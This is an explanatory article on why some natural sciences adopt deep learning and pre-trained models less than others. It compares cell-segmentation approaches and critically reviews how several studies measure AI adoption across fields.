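# Why some sciences use deep learning far less than others

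## What does it mean for a science to use deep learning?

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn their own features from data. Natural scientists use it to outline cells in microscope images, predict the shapes of proteins, detect earthquakes in seismic records, and speed up simulations of fluids and climate. Many no longer train their own networks, because other groups publish trained ones.

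Some sciences use these tools much more than others. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* that 1.7% of biology papers in 2024 used a large ready-made network as part of the method, against 0.5% of physics papers. Differences like this raise the questions of which fields use little deep learning, why they use little, and whether anyone should do something about it. Whether to act depends heavily on the cause. A field may lack data, computers, or people with the right skills and a reason to apply them, and public money might supply some of these. But if the field's problems don't suit deep learning, the money would be wasted.

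### Training, weights and cost

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. It starts with numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a microscope image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results on. The last layer produces the numbers the scientist wants, for instance the probability that each pixel lies inside a cell. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its size. A small object detector has about 3 million parameters, while the largest language models have more than 100 billion.

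Training is the search for good weights. They usually start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. The scientist supplies examples with known answers, such as images on which a person has outlined every cell, and a formula for the error *L* between the network's output and the right answer. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight *w*, and the software then replaces *w* with

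*w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps each step short. If raising a weight would raise the error, the weight goes down a little; if raising it would lower the error, it goes up. The software repeats this for every weight, over and over. Marks, Israel and colleagues (2025), in *CellSAM*, went through their training images 2,800 times to train one component of a network that outlines cells.

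Before deep learning, people did more of this work by hand. *Microscopy Cell Segmentation* (Martí-Pérez, Naranjo and Colomer, 2026) describes how an analyst in the early 2000s would separate cells from background with brightness thresholds and edge detectors, choose which properties to measure, and give the measurements to a simple classifier. That worked reasonably well on clean, high-contrast images and badly on crowded or noisy ones. A deep network finds useful features during training, but this requires examples and computing power.

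Outlining cells in training images and training the network can both be expensive. Marks and colleagues estimate that outlining costs about one US cent per cell, and an image contains hundreds to thousands of cells, so each training image costs between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars. Training their network then took six and a half days on eight data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many multiplications at once) and another day on a consumer GPU. It would have taken more computation if they had not started from the weights of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network from Meta that outlines objects in photographs. Meta had trained SAM on 11 million images with over a billion outlined objects, using 256 GPUs according to *IDCC-SAM*, a paper on cell counting.

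Using a trained network takes far less computation than training it. The computer only runs the calculation forwards, without measuring errors or adjusting the weights. Marks and colleagues report that their network processes an image in under a second on a GPU and in about 12 seconds on an ordinary processor. In the GPU time used for the main stage of training, it could process more than four million images.

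This difference in cost is why people share weights. A pre-trained model is a neural network distributed with the weights it learned, so that others can use it without repeating the training. A foundation model is a pre-trained model that was expensive to build and can be adapted to many tasks. Examples include SAM and AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that dominates foundation-model use in biology and chemistry. The line between the two terms is vague because nobody has fixed how expensive or adaptable a foundation model must be.

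An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Other models are available only through a company's servers. Trišović and colleagues found that 78% of the foundation models scientists have used since 2019 were open-weight. Open weights can still come with conditions. For example, the *Zebrafish Cellpose-SAM Fine-Tunes*, a set of cell-outlining models, are licensed only for non-commercial use.

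### Four ways to outline a cell

Suppose a biologist has several hundred microscope images of breast tissue and wants to measure every cell in them. The biologist first has to trace each cell's outline, a step called segmentation. To do this, the biologist can train a new network, run a pre-trained one unchanged, fine-tune a pre-trained one, or send the images to a company's model over the internet. Pachitariu and Stringer (2022) tried the first three on such images in *Cellpose 2.0*, using their free program Cellpose. They scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses cells, marks cells that aren't there, or outlines them inaccurately.

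A biologist who trains a new network makes every choice, including what counts as a cell, and starts from random weights. A new network trained on 426 hand-outlined cells scored 0.68, while one that started from Cellpose's published weights and trained on the same cells scored 0.73. The gap is modest, perhaps because Cellpose was then a fairly small network. Large networks seem to depend more on their earlier training. *SAMCell*, a cell-outlining model built on SAM, did markedly worse when trained from random weights.

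Martí-Pérez and colleagues trained a network called StarDist from scratch and compared it with a retrained version of Cellpose-SAM, a newer Cellpose model based on SAM. Cellpose-SAM did better on all five of their datasets. However, they left out the flipped and rotated copies of images that normally help a network learn from scratch, and they concede that this may have worsened StarDist's results.

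Running a pre-trained model unchanged takes the least effort. Cellpose's *Models* page lists four built-in models, three of them from June 2026, and the program downloads a model's weights the first time someone selects it. But the original Cellpose model scored only 0.36 on one breast-tissue image, partly because the annotators had followed different conventions. Those who outlined Cellpose's training images had skipped any nucleus without visible cytoplasm around it, while those who outlined the breast-tissue images had marked every nucleus. The model followed its own annotators' convention, which lowered its score.

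Newer models work on a wider range of images, but the choice of model still matters. Archit and Pape (2026), in *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*, tested several of them on 36 microscopy datasets. The models that specialists had adapted to microscopy beat SAM3, the latest general-purpose version of SAM, which takes short phrases as instructions. SAM3 was also sensitive to wording. On one set of nuclei, it scored 0.51 on their accuracy measure with the phrase "bright spots", 0.37 with "cell", and almost zero with the correct term, "nucleus". A biologist who tried only the correct term could have concluded that the model didn't work on these images.

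Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained model further on a smaller set of one's own data. In Pachitariu and Stringer's test, fine-tuning on four small images of breast tissue raised the score on that same image from 0.36 to 0.68. Sixteen images raised it to 0.76, and using all 524 available images brought no further gain. A biologist would correct the model's outlines on one image, retrain, and move on to the next. Each round of retraining takes less than a minute on a GPU, and an annotator working this way needed one to two hours per type of image. Later methods can change very little of the network. *Prompt-Tuning SAM* (2025), for example, describes a way to adapt SAM by adjusting 2,048 parameters with 16 training images.

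Laboratories with deadlines often fine-tune ready-made models. *Optimizing deep learning-based segmentation of densely packed cells using cell surface markers* describes a group studying biopsies of inflamed skin that found such models promising but not good enough for practical use, so it trained them further. Training can still be slow. For three-dimensional images of live tissue, *Single cell resolution 3D imaging and segmentation within intact live tissues* reports a computing time of about two hours for 100 passes through 3,468 image slices, and nearly two days for 2,000 passes. Fine-tuning also doesn't always work. Marks and colleagues found that ten extra annotated images per cell line were enough to restore their model's performance on several lines, but not on cells whose shapes were very different from those in its original training data.

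The last option is to send the images to a company's model, through a web page or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). The company keeps the weights and does the computing, so the biologist needs no GPU. But the images have to leave the laboratory, which may be a problem with patients' tissue, and the biologist depends on the company to keep the model available. Adapting the model is also harder. Trišović and colleagues found that scientists customized open models in 40% of the cases where they used them, and closed models in 18%. Neither Archit and Pape nor Martí-Pérez and colleagues tested a company's service, so it is unclear how well one would outline the breast-tissue cells.

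An open model that runs on someone else's computer is easy to confuse with a company's closed model. Cellpose, for example, offers its model online with nothing to install. Biologists who don't want to send their images over the internet can download the same weights and run the model on their own computers.

### Using deep learning and reusing models

Only the first of the biologist's four options involves no pre-trained model, but it is still deep learning. A field could therefore train many networks of its own and still rank low in any count of reused models.

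Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, counted papers that used deep learning and, separately, those that reused a pre-trained model. They searched the journals of four open-access publishers for terms such as "deep learning" and "pre-trained model", then used a language model to classify the natural-science papers they found. Of the 4,656 papers that used deep learning, 1,833 (39%) reused a pre-trained model. Environmental science had the third most deep-learning papers (899) but was not in the top three for reuse, where agricultural and biological sciences ranked third with 357 papers.

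Field size alone does not explain this. Agricultural and biological sciences had fewer than 899 deep-learning papers, so more than 39.7% of those papers must have reused a model. Environmental science had fewer than 357 papers that reused a model, so its share must be below 39.7%. These figures are not enough to calculate the gap between the two shares. Because Synovic and colleagues picked their papers by keyword, the counts also cannot show how common deep learning or model reuse is in a field as a whole.

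Trišović and colleagues counted 0.5% of physics papers as using ready-made models. A group that trains a small network on its own simulated particle collisions is also using deep learning, but isn't included in that figure, so it may be a poor measure of how much deep learning physicists do.

### What "under-served" means

A field is under-served if using deep learning more would improve its work enough to justify the money and time. A low rate of use is not enough to show this. There must also be evidence that more use would bring this benefit, and that something other than good judgement is keeping scientists from it.

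Trišović and colleagues compare the roughly 1% of papers that use foundation models with the estimated 36% of biomedical studies that use microscopy. They infer that there is significant room for growth if the models are as important as microscopes. But by the end of their discussion they have dropped this condition and treat the low figure as "yet-unrealized potential". They may well be right about many fields, but the percentage does not show which ones.

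The biologist's case shows how the judgement can go either way. Tracing the cells by hand is sensible with 20 images and a free afternoon, and a department full of such projects would use almost no deep learning and have no unmet need for it. Tracing 10,000 images by hand is impractical. If the laboratory also has no GPU, whether it is missing out depends on how much accuracy it would lose by using a smaller model, and on whether its research question needs that accuracy. *SAMCell* takes about 5 seconds per image on a good consumer GPU and 2 minutes 20 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 10,000 images would take 14 hours on the GPU and 16 days on the processor. Smaller models take a few seconds per image on the same processor.

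High use of deep learning in a field does not mean that most of its laboratories are able to use it. A few well-equipped laboratories could publish all of the field's many deep-learning papers, while the rest have suitable problems but no way to get started.

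## How is uptake measured, and why do the figures disagree?

Suppose the biologist fine-tunes Cellpose on the breast-tissue images, measures the cells and publishes a paper about tumours. The abstract mentions only "automated image analysis", but the methods section names Cellpose and cites the paper that introduced it. Searching abstracts for "neural network" will miss the biologist's paper. It will appear in a list of papers that cite Cellpose, but so will review articles whose authors never ran the program.

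Published estimates of AI's share of scientific papers range from under 1% to almost 9%, largely because researchers count different things. Some count adoption, which means using or fine-tuning a model as part of a study's method. Others count engagement, which means any mention of AI terms, even in an essay on chatbot ethics. Researchers also measure these counts against different sets of papers.

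### Searching for keywords

The early large studies searched titles, abstracts and keywords for a list of terms. In *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier searched Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and conference proceedings, for 30 phrases. To choose them, they trained a program on 197,439 abstracts from computer science, mathematics and statistics. The program placed words that occur in similar contexts close together, and they took the phrases from the cluster around "deep learning". The search matched 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018.

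The count depended heavily on the search terms. "Deep learning" alone matched 15,085 documents, and adding "neural network" raised the total to 219,782. A list of 30 terms that included generic ones such as "supervised learning" would have matched 639,317. "Neural network" also matches some papers about biological neurons, but Bianchini and colleagues kept it because they thought the confusion was confined to neuroscience.

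Later studies searched more broadly. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (2023), Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues searched 137 million publications for 214 AI phrases compiled by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and found at least one in 5.3% of publications by 2021. In *Oil & Water?* (2024), Duede, Dolan and colleagues drew up their own list of terms and found that nearly 9% of papers from 2022 matched it. They had experts remove misleading terms, such as "ML", which can mean millilitre as well as machine learning.

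Even with carefully chosen terms, a keyword search measures engagement with AI, not just its use. Duede and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell papers that use AI from those that develop or discuss it. This can distort comparisons between fields. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in research, growth since 2022 has been especially strong in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where AI's effects on society have become a major subject of study.

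### Following citations to models

Another approach is to list known models and count the papers that cite them. This shows which model a paper is about, but authors often cite models they haven't used. Trišović and colleagues estimate that over the past five years, counting citations would have overstated the adoption of foundation models by 160%. That is 260 citing papers for every 100 that adopted a model, so more than 60% of the citing papers would have been counted wrongly. The gap may be wider for language models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) reports that only 21% of the papers citing such models (22,504 of 108,514) had adopted one.

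Trišović and colleagues examined the text around each citation to tell whether a paper used a model or only cited it. They selected 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 from 2,100 AI systems catalogued by Epoch AI, a research organisation. They then searched Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific literature, for papers that cite those models. The October 2026 version of their study covers 522,248 citing papers with 1.4 million in-text citations.

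For each citation, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini the surrounding three sentences and asked it whether the paper mentioned the cited model only as background, used it unchanged, or trained it further. A paper counted as customizing a model if at least one citation fell in the last category. The researchers also tried other methods, including giving a language model the whole paper, but three sentences worked best.

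They checked the classifier against 100 hand-labelled sentences per category. It mistook 2.8% of background citations for use and 1.8% for customization, so it wrongly treated 4.6% as adoption. The risk is higher for a whole paper, because a single wrong label makes the paper an adopter. If the errors are independent, a paper with *n* background citations and no real use has a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ

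of counting as an adopter. That is 4.6% for one citation, 13% for three and 38% for ten.

Trišović and colleagues correct for this. Take all the papers with the same number of citing sentences. Let *s* be the share with exactly one adoption label, and *h* the share of those that turn out to be false when a person checks them. Let *q* be the probability that a false adopter has just one wrong label and not several. The share of papers that are false adopters, *F*, is then

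*F* = *s* · *h* / *q*

Suppose 5% of papers with ten citing sentences have exactly one adoption label, and half of those labels are wrong. The error rates above give *q* = 0.80, so *F* is 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.80, or about 3%. The researchers subtract these false adopters from their totals. Their estimates of *h* are rough because they labelled only 20 sentences for each type of paper they sampled, but without the correction they would have overstated adoption by 22% and customization by 124%.

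The measured rate of customization is more sensitive to classification errors because customization is rare. In 2024, 0.3% of papers customized a foundation model, 1.1% used one unchanged and 2.5% only cited one. If a classifier mislabeled 5% of the last two groups, which together make up 3.6% of papers, as customization, the measured rate would rise by 0.18 percentage points to 0.48%, which is 60% too high. Missing 5% of the papers that did customize a model would lower the rate only to 0.285%. This is why Trišović and colleagues correct only for false positives.

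The same kind of error can make differences between fields look smaller than they are. If another field also had 3.6% of papers citing or using models, but a true rate of 0.1%, the classifier's estimate would be 0.28%. A threefold difference between the two fields would then appear as a 1.7-fold difference. For some groups of papers with little adoption, the estimated correction was larger than the number of adopters found. The researchers give no absolute figures in those cases, and they did not correct their growth rates for biology and chemistry.

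Missing papers and models cause other problems. The classifier needs a paper's text, so it can only handle open-access papers. If 300 papers cited a model in a given year and the researchers could obtain 100 of them, each of the 100 counts three times. This works only if the share of citing papers that use the model is about the same for closed papers as for open ones. The researchers left 11 fields, including geology and agricultural and food sciences, out of their main results because too few papers were available.

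Semantic Scholar also covers mainly English-language publications, and Epoch AI's catalogue favours prominent models, many with over 1,000 citations, so a specialist model that is popular in one small field could easily be missing. Finally, some authors cite a model only in the introduction, not where they describe using it, and the classifier would probably label that citation as background.

### Classifying abstracts

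*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) took a broader approach that doesn't depend on a list of models. It classified the abstracts of 227 million works from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly literature, published between 1960 and 2024. A small open-weight language model first extracted the sentences about methods. Given only those sentences, it then listed the methods and classified whether any involved AI. Separating the steps helps to exclude abstracts that mention AI only in passing. The job took 92 hours on 96 data-centre GPUs.

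The result measures adoption of AI, which here includes much more than deep learning. For example, the people who checked the classifications had instructions to count genetic algorithms as AI. These algorithms search for good solutions by repeatedly mixing and altering candidates.

Five people checked a sample of 911 abstracts, with three assigned to each. They settled their disagreements, then compared their answers with the language model's to decide on final labels. According to these labels, 85.8% of the works that the model labelled as AI did use AI (its precision), and the model found 97.9% of the works that used AI (its recall). The final labels may slightly favour the model because people compared their answers with its answers before deciding on them. Precision was 83.0% and recall 96.2% against the labels that the people had agreed on before that comparison.

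Castro-Torres and colleagues also report 6.7% false negatives and 0.88% false positives, and argue that they are therefore unlikely to have overestimated adoption. These two figures appear to be swapped, because 85.8% precision and 97.9% recall imply nearly eight false positives for every false negative.

But the balance of errors is probably different in the full collection. About a third of the 911 abstracts came from works the model had labelled as AI, a much larger share than in the collection as a whole. The published figures imply that the model missed about six AI works among the 600 or so it had labelled otherwise, or 1%. If it labelled 3% of all works as AI, and 1% of the rest were also AI, it would have missed roughly a quarter of all AI works. Six papers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true recall is probably well below 97.9%. Castro-Torres and colleagues may be right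 that they did not overestimate adoption, although their error figures don't show it.

They also searched the same abstracts for 60 AI terms to compare engagement and adoption. Engagement has long exceeded adoption in the physical sciences and engineering, where many researchers develop AI methods, and in the social sciences and humanities, where many discuss them. It has consistently done so in the life sciences only since about 2002, and in the health sciences only since about 2014. Keyword counts therefore overstate adoption more in some fields than in others.

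### What abstracts leave out

Abstracts are short, and many authors use them to report findings rather than methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues compared the abstracts and full texts of 347,522 articles in *PLOS ONE*, an open-access journal that covers all the sciences. They found AI methods in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the full texts, so a search of abstracts alone would miss most of the papers that use AI.

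Counting only abstracts would also exaggerate some differences between fields. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was 5.0% in abstracts and 17.0% in full texts, compared with 1.6% and 7.1% in the life sciences. The physical sciences and engineering rate was therefore 3.1 times the life sciences rate in abstracts, but only 2.4 times in full texts. Part of this gap comes from the measure, perhaps because life scientists are less likely to mention AI in the abstract when they use it. But the gap with the medical sciences, where the share was 1.5% in abstracts and 4.5% in full texts, was slightly wider in full texts (3.8 times) than in abstracts (3.3 times).

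Measured growth also depends on whether abstracts or full texts are searched. From the period up to 2019 to the years 2020 to 2024, the share of AI papers rose about fourfold in abstracts, from 1.1% to 4.6%, but only roughly doubled in full texts, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Some of the growth in abstract counts seems to come from authors mentioning AI more prominently.

The full-text figures also have weaknesses. Castro-Torres and colleagues did not check them for false positives, and a longer text gives the classifier more chances to make one. They think 7.6% is too high for science as a whole because *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly empirical, quantitative work. The comparison between fields is probably more useful than the percentages themselves, provided the classifier makes similar errors in each field.

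### From 0.75% to 5.3%

Trišović and colleagues note that earlier estimates of AI adoption range from 0.75% by 2025 to 5.3% by 2021. The lower figure comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a language model called BERT to classify papers by title and abstract, and identified 310,957 AI papers among 41.3 million natural-science papers published from 1980 to 2025. The 0.75% is therefore an average over 45 years, during most of which scientists hardly used AI. The rate for 2025 alone must be much higher, so the two estimates don't show that AI use fell after 2021.

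The 5.3% comes from Hajkowicz and colleagues and describes only the end of their period. Averaging over all their publications since 1960 gives 3.1 million out of 137 million, or 2.3%, which removes about two thirds of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of fields, since Hajkowicz and colleagues included computer science, where 25.7% of publications in 2021 matched an AI phrase. They also counted every paper that contained a phrase, whereas BERT classified each paper as a whole as involving AI or not.

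Even classifiers with the same purpose disagree. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that Hao and colleagues' classifier and a newer language model differed on about a fifth of AI papers. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI. Hao and colleagues list principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing data with many variables, among the most common AI methods in science, while Castro-Torres and colleagues count it as ordinary statistics.

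The table shows how much the main estimates differ in what they count.

| Study | What counts | Out of which papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchini and colleagues | Any of 30 deep-learning phrases | Web of Science, by area | 1.0% in physical sciences, 0.3% in life sciences and biomedicine (2018) |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | Any of 214 AI phrases | Peer-reviewed publications in all fields | 5.3% (2021) |
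| Duede and colleagues | Any term from an AI list | Papers with English abstracts in 20 fields | Nearly 9% (2022) |
| Hao and colleagues | Title and abstract classified as AI research | Natural-science papers | 0.75% (1980–2025 combined) |
| Trišović and colleagues | Use or fine-tuning of a listed foundation model | All publications | 1.5% (2024) |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI among the methods in the abstract | Works whose abstracts report a method | 10.7% in physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in life sciences (2024) |

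The last two rows differ partly because Castro-Torres and colleagues also counted networks that scientists train from scratch and decades-old machine-learning methods. None of the six studies measures exactly the share of papers that use deep learning. Bianchini and colleagues come closest in subject, but they counted mentions of deep learning rather than its use, and their data end in 2018.

The figures also depend on which papers are in the denominator. Castro-Torres and colleagues divide by the number of works that report a method, reasoning that purely theoretical or conceptual papers have little occasion to use AI. About half of all works reported a method in 2024, so their 10.7% would be roughly 5% of all works. Duede and colleagues could search only papers with abstracts, which excluded more than half of the 214 million records they started with.

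Researchers also have to decide which field a paper belongs to. Hajkowicz and colleagues go by the journal, so a biology paper in a computing journal counts as computer science. Trišović and colleagues, like Hao and colleagues, count a paper in every field it belongs to. In Hao and colleagues' data, the totals for the six natural sciences add up to 59.2 million papers, but only 41.3 million are distinct. This double counting makes neighbouring fields look more alike. Trišović and colleagues found that the protein model AlphaFold accounts for 11% of foundation-model adoption in materials science, but some of these papers may really be biochemistry.

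Broad labels can also mislead. The 10.7% for "physical sciences and engineering" includes computer science, where the rate was 23.5%, so it is a poor guide to the rates in physics or chemistry.

### Use that nobody reports

All these methods depend on what authors write down. Many scientists now use language models to write code, search the literature or polish their prose, often without mentioning it. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates from shifts in word frequency that 15.3% of civil and environmental engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025 were written with help from language models. A count of research methods would miss almost all of this use.

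Trišović and colleagues deliberately leave out models that a paper used but doesn't mention. They argue that an unmentioned model was probably not central to the results, because journals expect authors to report whatever readers need to interpret and repeat a study. This is reasonable for a model used for proofreading, but less convincing for one that wrote the analysis code, since a mistake in the code could change the findings.

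Counts can also miss important uses of a model when it is built into other software. A biologist who outlines cells with Cellpose-SAM, which is built on Meta's SAM, may cite the Cellpose paper but not SAM. If the list of models includes SAM but not Cellpose, the paper won't count, even though the study depends on a foundation model. Fields whose scientists mostly use deep learning through ready-made programs could therefore rank too low.

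## Which natural sciences use pre-trained models most and least?

Among the natural sciences that Trišović and colleagues rank, environmental science and biology use foundation models most, and materials science and physics use them least. In 2024, scientists used or fine-tuned a foundation model in 1.9% of environmental science papers and 1.7% of biology papers, compared with 0.6% in materials science and 0.5% in physics. All these rates are far below the 19% in computer science.

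Other counts give a partly different order. Castro-Torres and colleagues count every AI method reported in an abstract, including networks that scientists trained themselves. Synovic and colleagues look only at papers that use deep learning and count how many reuse a pre-trained model. The table compares the three counts.

| Field | Trišović and colleagues: papers adopting a foundation model, 2024 | Trišović and colleagues: yearly growth in unmodified use, 2020–2023 | Castro-Torres and colleagues: AI among papers reporting a method, 2024 | Synovic and colleagues: reuse among deep-learning papers, 2000–2025 |
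|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental science | 1.9% | 14% | – | below 39.7% |
| Biology | 1.7% | 107%* | – | – |
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | – | – | above 5% (molecular biology) | 44% |
| Neuroscience | – | – | 10% | 35% |
| Plant science | – | – | above 5% | – |
| Ecology | – | – | below 1% | – |
| Agricultural and biological sciences | omitted | – | below 1% | above 39.7% |
| Medicine | 1.0% | 25% | 3–4% in most health fields | – |
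| Chemistry | 0.9% | 162%* | one of the two lowest in the physical sciences | – |
| Materials science | 0.6% | 29% | one of the two lowest in the physical sciences | – |
| Physics | 0.5% | 21% | above chemistry and materials science | – |
| Geology and Earth science | omitted | – | above chemistry and materials science | – |
| Computer science | 19% | 19% | 23.5% | – |

A dash means the study gives no separate figure, and an asterisk marks a growth rate not corrected for false positives. Percentages can be compared within a column but not across columns, because the denominators differ. For example, the 44% for biochemistry is a share of papers that use deep learning, so it doesn't conflict with the 1.7% for biology as a whole.

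### Foundation models

Environmental science's adoption rate is nearly four times that of physics, but the difference is only 14 papers in every thousand. The order of neighbouring fields is less certain. Chemistry and medicine differ by 0.1 percentage points, which could be mostly rounding. Environmental science may rank above biology because field labels are loose. Since 2023, AlphaFold has made up 10% of foundation-model adoption in environmental science, and many of those papers are probably biochemistry with an environmental label. Without the AlphaFold papers, the rate would be about 1.7%, the same as in biology.

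Counting only fine-tuning changes the order. Trišović and colleagues report the share of each field's adopters that have customized a model since 2023. Multiplying that share by the field's 2024 adoption rate gives a rough estimate of what share of papers fine-tuned one: 0.7% in environmental science, 0.4% in medicine, 0.3% in biology, 0.2% in both materials science and physics, and 0.1% in chemistry. Chemistry drops from fourth place to last because only 11% of its adopters customized a model, compared with 46% in physics. Most of chemistry's adoption is of AlphaFold, which scientists apparently tend to use without modifying it.

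This ranking omits geology, geography, and agricultural and food sciences. The researchers excluded any field in which each paper they could read had to represent at least 15 papers in 2024, which also removed eight fields outside the natural sciences. The most detailed count of foundation-model use therefore has no reliable figure for these natural sciences, and any claim that they lag in using such models is a guess.

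Trišović and colleagues report that 17 of all 23 fields had reached 1% adoption by 2024. Four of the other six were physics, materials science, chemistry and economics, so at most two of the omitted fields can have been below 1%. At least one of geology, geography and agricultural science must therefore have reached 1%, twice the rate in physics. This is weak evidence, because it relies on the same thin data that led the researchers to omit these fields.

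### AI methods of every kind

AI use varies widely within the life sciences. In the data of Castro-Torres and colleagues, 10% of the neuroscience works that reported a method in 2024 used AI. The share was above 5% in molecular biology and plant science, but below 1% in ecology and the general category of agricultural and biological sciences. Neuroscience's share was therefore more than ten times that of ecology, a much wider gap than the one between the life sciences as a whole (4.4%) and the physical sciences and engineering (10.7%). The health sciences varied much less, with most fields between 3% and 4% and cardiology highest at 5.4%.

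Chemistry and materials science had the lowest rates of AI use in the physical sciences and engineering, but that group also includes the study's two heaviest users, computer science and control engineering. Chemistry and materials science still used AI more than most fields in the life, health and social sciences. Castro-Torres and colleagues give no exact figures for the two fields, but most health fields were at 3% to 4%, so the two were probably at 3% or more.

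Earth science must rank above the low users on this measure, because it belongs to the same group as chemistry and materials science. It also ranks high in a count of papers that mention AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that 8.8% of Earth science publications in 2025 were related to AI, compared with 6.5% in the life sciences and 5.8% in the physical sciences. All three shares were below 1% in 2010.

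It is unclear what "Earth science" covers in those figures, though. Stanford HAI lists geology, geophysics, meteorology and oceanography under the physical sciences. The three groups' AI papers add up to about 82,400, or about 80,150 without double counting, so only around 2,300 papers can belong to more than one group. Most of the 20,460 Earth science papers must therefore come from outside those four fields. The 8.8% may describe environmental monitoring or satellite imaging better than it describes geology.

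### Reuse among papers that use deep learning

Synovic and colleagues searched journals published by BMJ, F1000, Frontiers and PLOS. Their six search terms, which included "Hugging Face", a website for sharing models, matched 17,718 papers from 2000 to 2025. OpenAlex indexed 17,364 of these, and other works had cited 14,998 of them at least once. Of the cited papers, 7,212 were in the natural sciences, and 6,956 had full text in a suitable format.

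A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, then classified the 6,956 papers. It labeled 4,656 of them (67%) as using deep learning and 1,833 of those (39%) as reusing a pre-trained model. The researchers compared 20 of its answers with their own and revised its instructions until the two agreed 90% of the time. This check is weak because 18 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 68% and 99%, and instructions tuned on a few examples usually do somewhat worse on new ones.

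The paper also contradicts itself about how many papers used deep learning. It states that papers without deep learning outnumbered those with it every year, but by its own totals, two thirds of all the papers used deep learning. The totals are probably right, since the later steps build on them.

Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology have the most papers that reuse a pre-trained model, with 888, followed by neuroscience with 416 and agricultural and biological sciences with 357. Synovic and colleagues conclude that biochemistry "has outpaced other natural scientific fields". But biochemistry makes up 37% of their sample, and chemistry only 2.3%, or roughly 160 papers. Even if all of those chemistry papers had reused a model, chemistry would have less than a fifth of biochemistry's total.

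Dividing by the number of deep-learning papers in each field removes most of this problem. Biochemistry's reuse rate is 888/2,015, or 44%, and neuroscience's is 416/1,199, or 35%. Biochemistry stays ahead, but by much less than its total suggests, and neuroscience falls from second place to below the average of 39%. Agricultural and biological sciences overtake neuroscience with a rate above 39.7%, while environmental science has a rate below 39.7%.

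These rates still don't represent deep learning in each field as a whole. Searching for "pre-trained model" and "Hugging Face" brings in papers that are especially likely to reuse a pre-trained model, so 39% is probably too high. Requiring at least one citation also excludes many of the newest papers.

The sample is too small and its labels too loose to rank physics or chemistry. Synovic and colleagues give three example papers for each field. Those for physics and astronomy are about social dynamics, trends in online public opinion, and finding the source of something that spreads through a network. OpenAlex assigned them to physics, perhaps because physicists also study networks. If these three are representative, the 3% of the sample labelled physics includes few papers about particles, materials or stars. All three chemistry examples use mass spectrometry on biological samples, and one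 of them is about diagnosing skin cancer.

### How scientists reuse the models

Synovic and colleagues divide reuse into three kinds. Adaptation means changing an existing model to do a different task, usually by fine-tuning. In one of their examples, a group retrained a ready-made image-recognition network to classify the footprints of large plant-eating dinosaurs. Deployment means converting a model to run in different software or on different hardware. Conceptual reuse means rebuilding a model from its published description.

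The study found adaptation in 1,329 of 1,833 papers, deployment in 318 and conceptual reuse in 50, so at least 136 papers fit none of the three kinds. It gives the share for adaptation as 70.29%, but the counts give 72.5%. Either the adaptation count or the percentage is wrong, though the difference is too small to affect the ranking.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Trišović and colleagues that only 19% of biology's adopters have customized a model since 2023. Part of the reason is probably that none of the three categories clearly covers the simplest form of reuse, running a model unchanged on one's own data, so the language model may have classified some of those papers as adaptation. The two studies also searched for papers differently. AlphaFold makes up about half of biology's recent foundation-model adoption, and a biologist who runs it once and cites it may never write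 "deep learning" or "pre-trained model", while someone who fine-tunes an image network almost certainly will. The 72.5% therefore applies to scientists who write about their models in some detail, and doesn't show that most biologists who use a pre-trained model fine-tune it.

Synovic and colleagues also used a language model to sort papers by the stage of research at which scientists used pre-trained models. It assigned 1,123 papers (61%) to testing, which here means running a pre-trained model on experimental data. It assigned 265 (14%) to analysis, 115 (6%) to background, 55 (3%) to forming a hypothesis and only 5 to observation. The researchers suggest that scientists may be missing an opportunity to use pre-trained models earlier in their work.

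The evidence that scientists use pre-trained models mostly in the testing stage is weak. Papers mostly name a model when describing how it was used, so almost any method would look concentrated in testing. Few papers report how their hypotheses were developed, and Synovic and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may use language models to help design a study without disclosing it. The stages are also poorly defined. The paper's main text defines "background" as deriving testable predictions from a model, but the instructions to the language model defined it as reviewing earlier work.

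### Which placements hold

Molecular biology is a fairly heavy user on every measure that covers it. It has the highest known reuse rate among deep-learning papers, it is one of three life sciences above 5% for AI methods, and biology as a whole ranks second for foundation models. But Castro-Torres and colleagues also have a more general category for biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, which was below 5%. Materials science is low for a physical science on both measures that cover it.

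The sizes of the estimates are also roughly compatible. In the life sciences, about half of all works report a method, and 4.4% of those use AI, which is about 2.2% of all life-science works. If 44% of the works using AI reused a pre-trained model, as in biochemistry, they would make up about 1.0% of all life-science works, compared with the 1.7% that Trišović and colleagues found for biology. The 1.0% should be the lower of the two because it is based on abstracts, which often leave out the methods.

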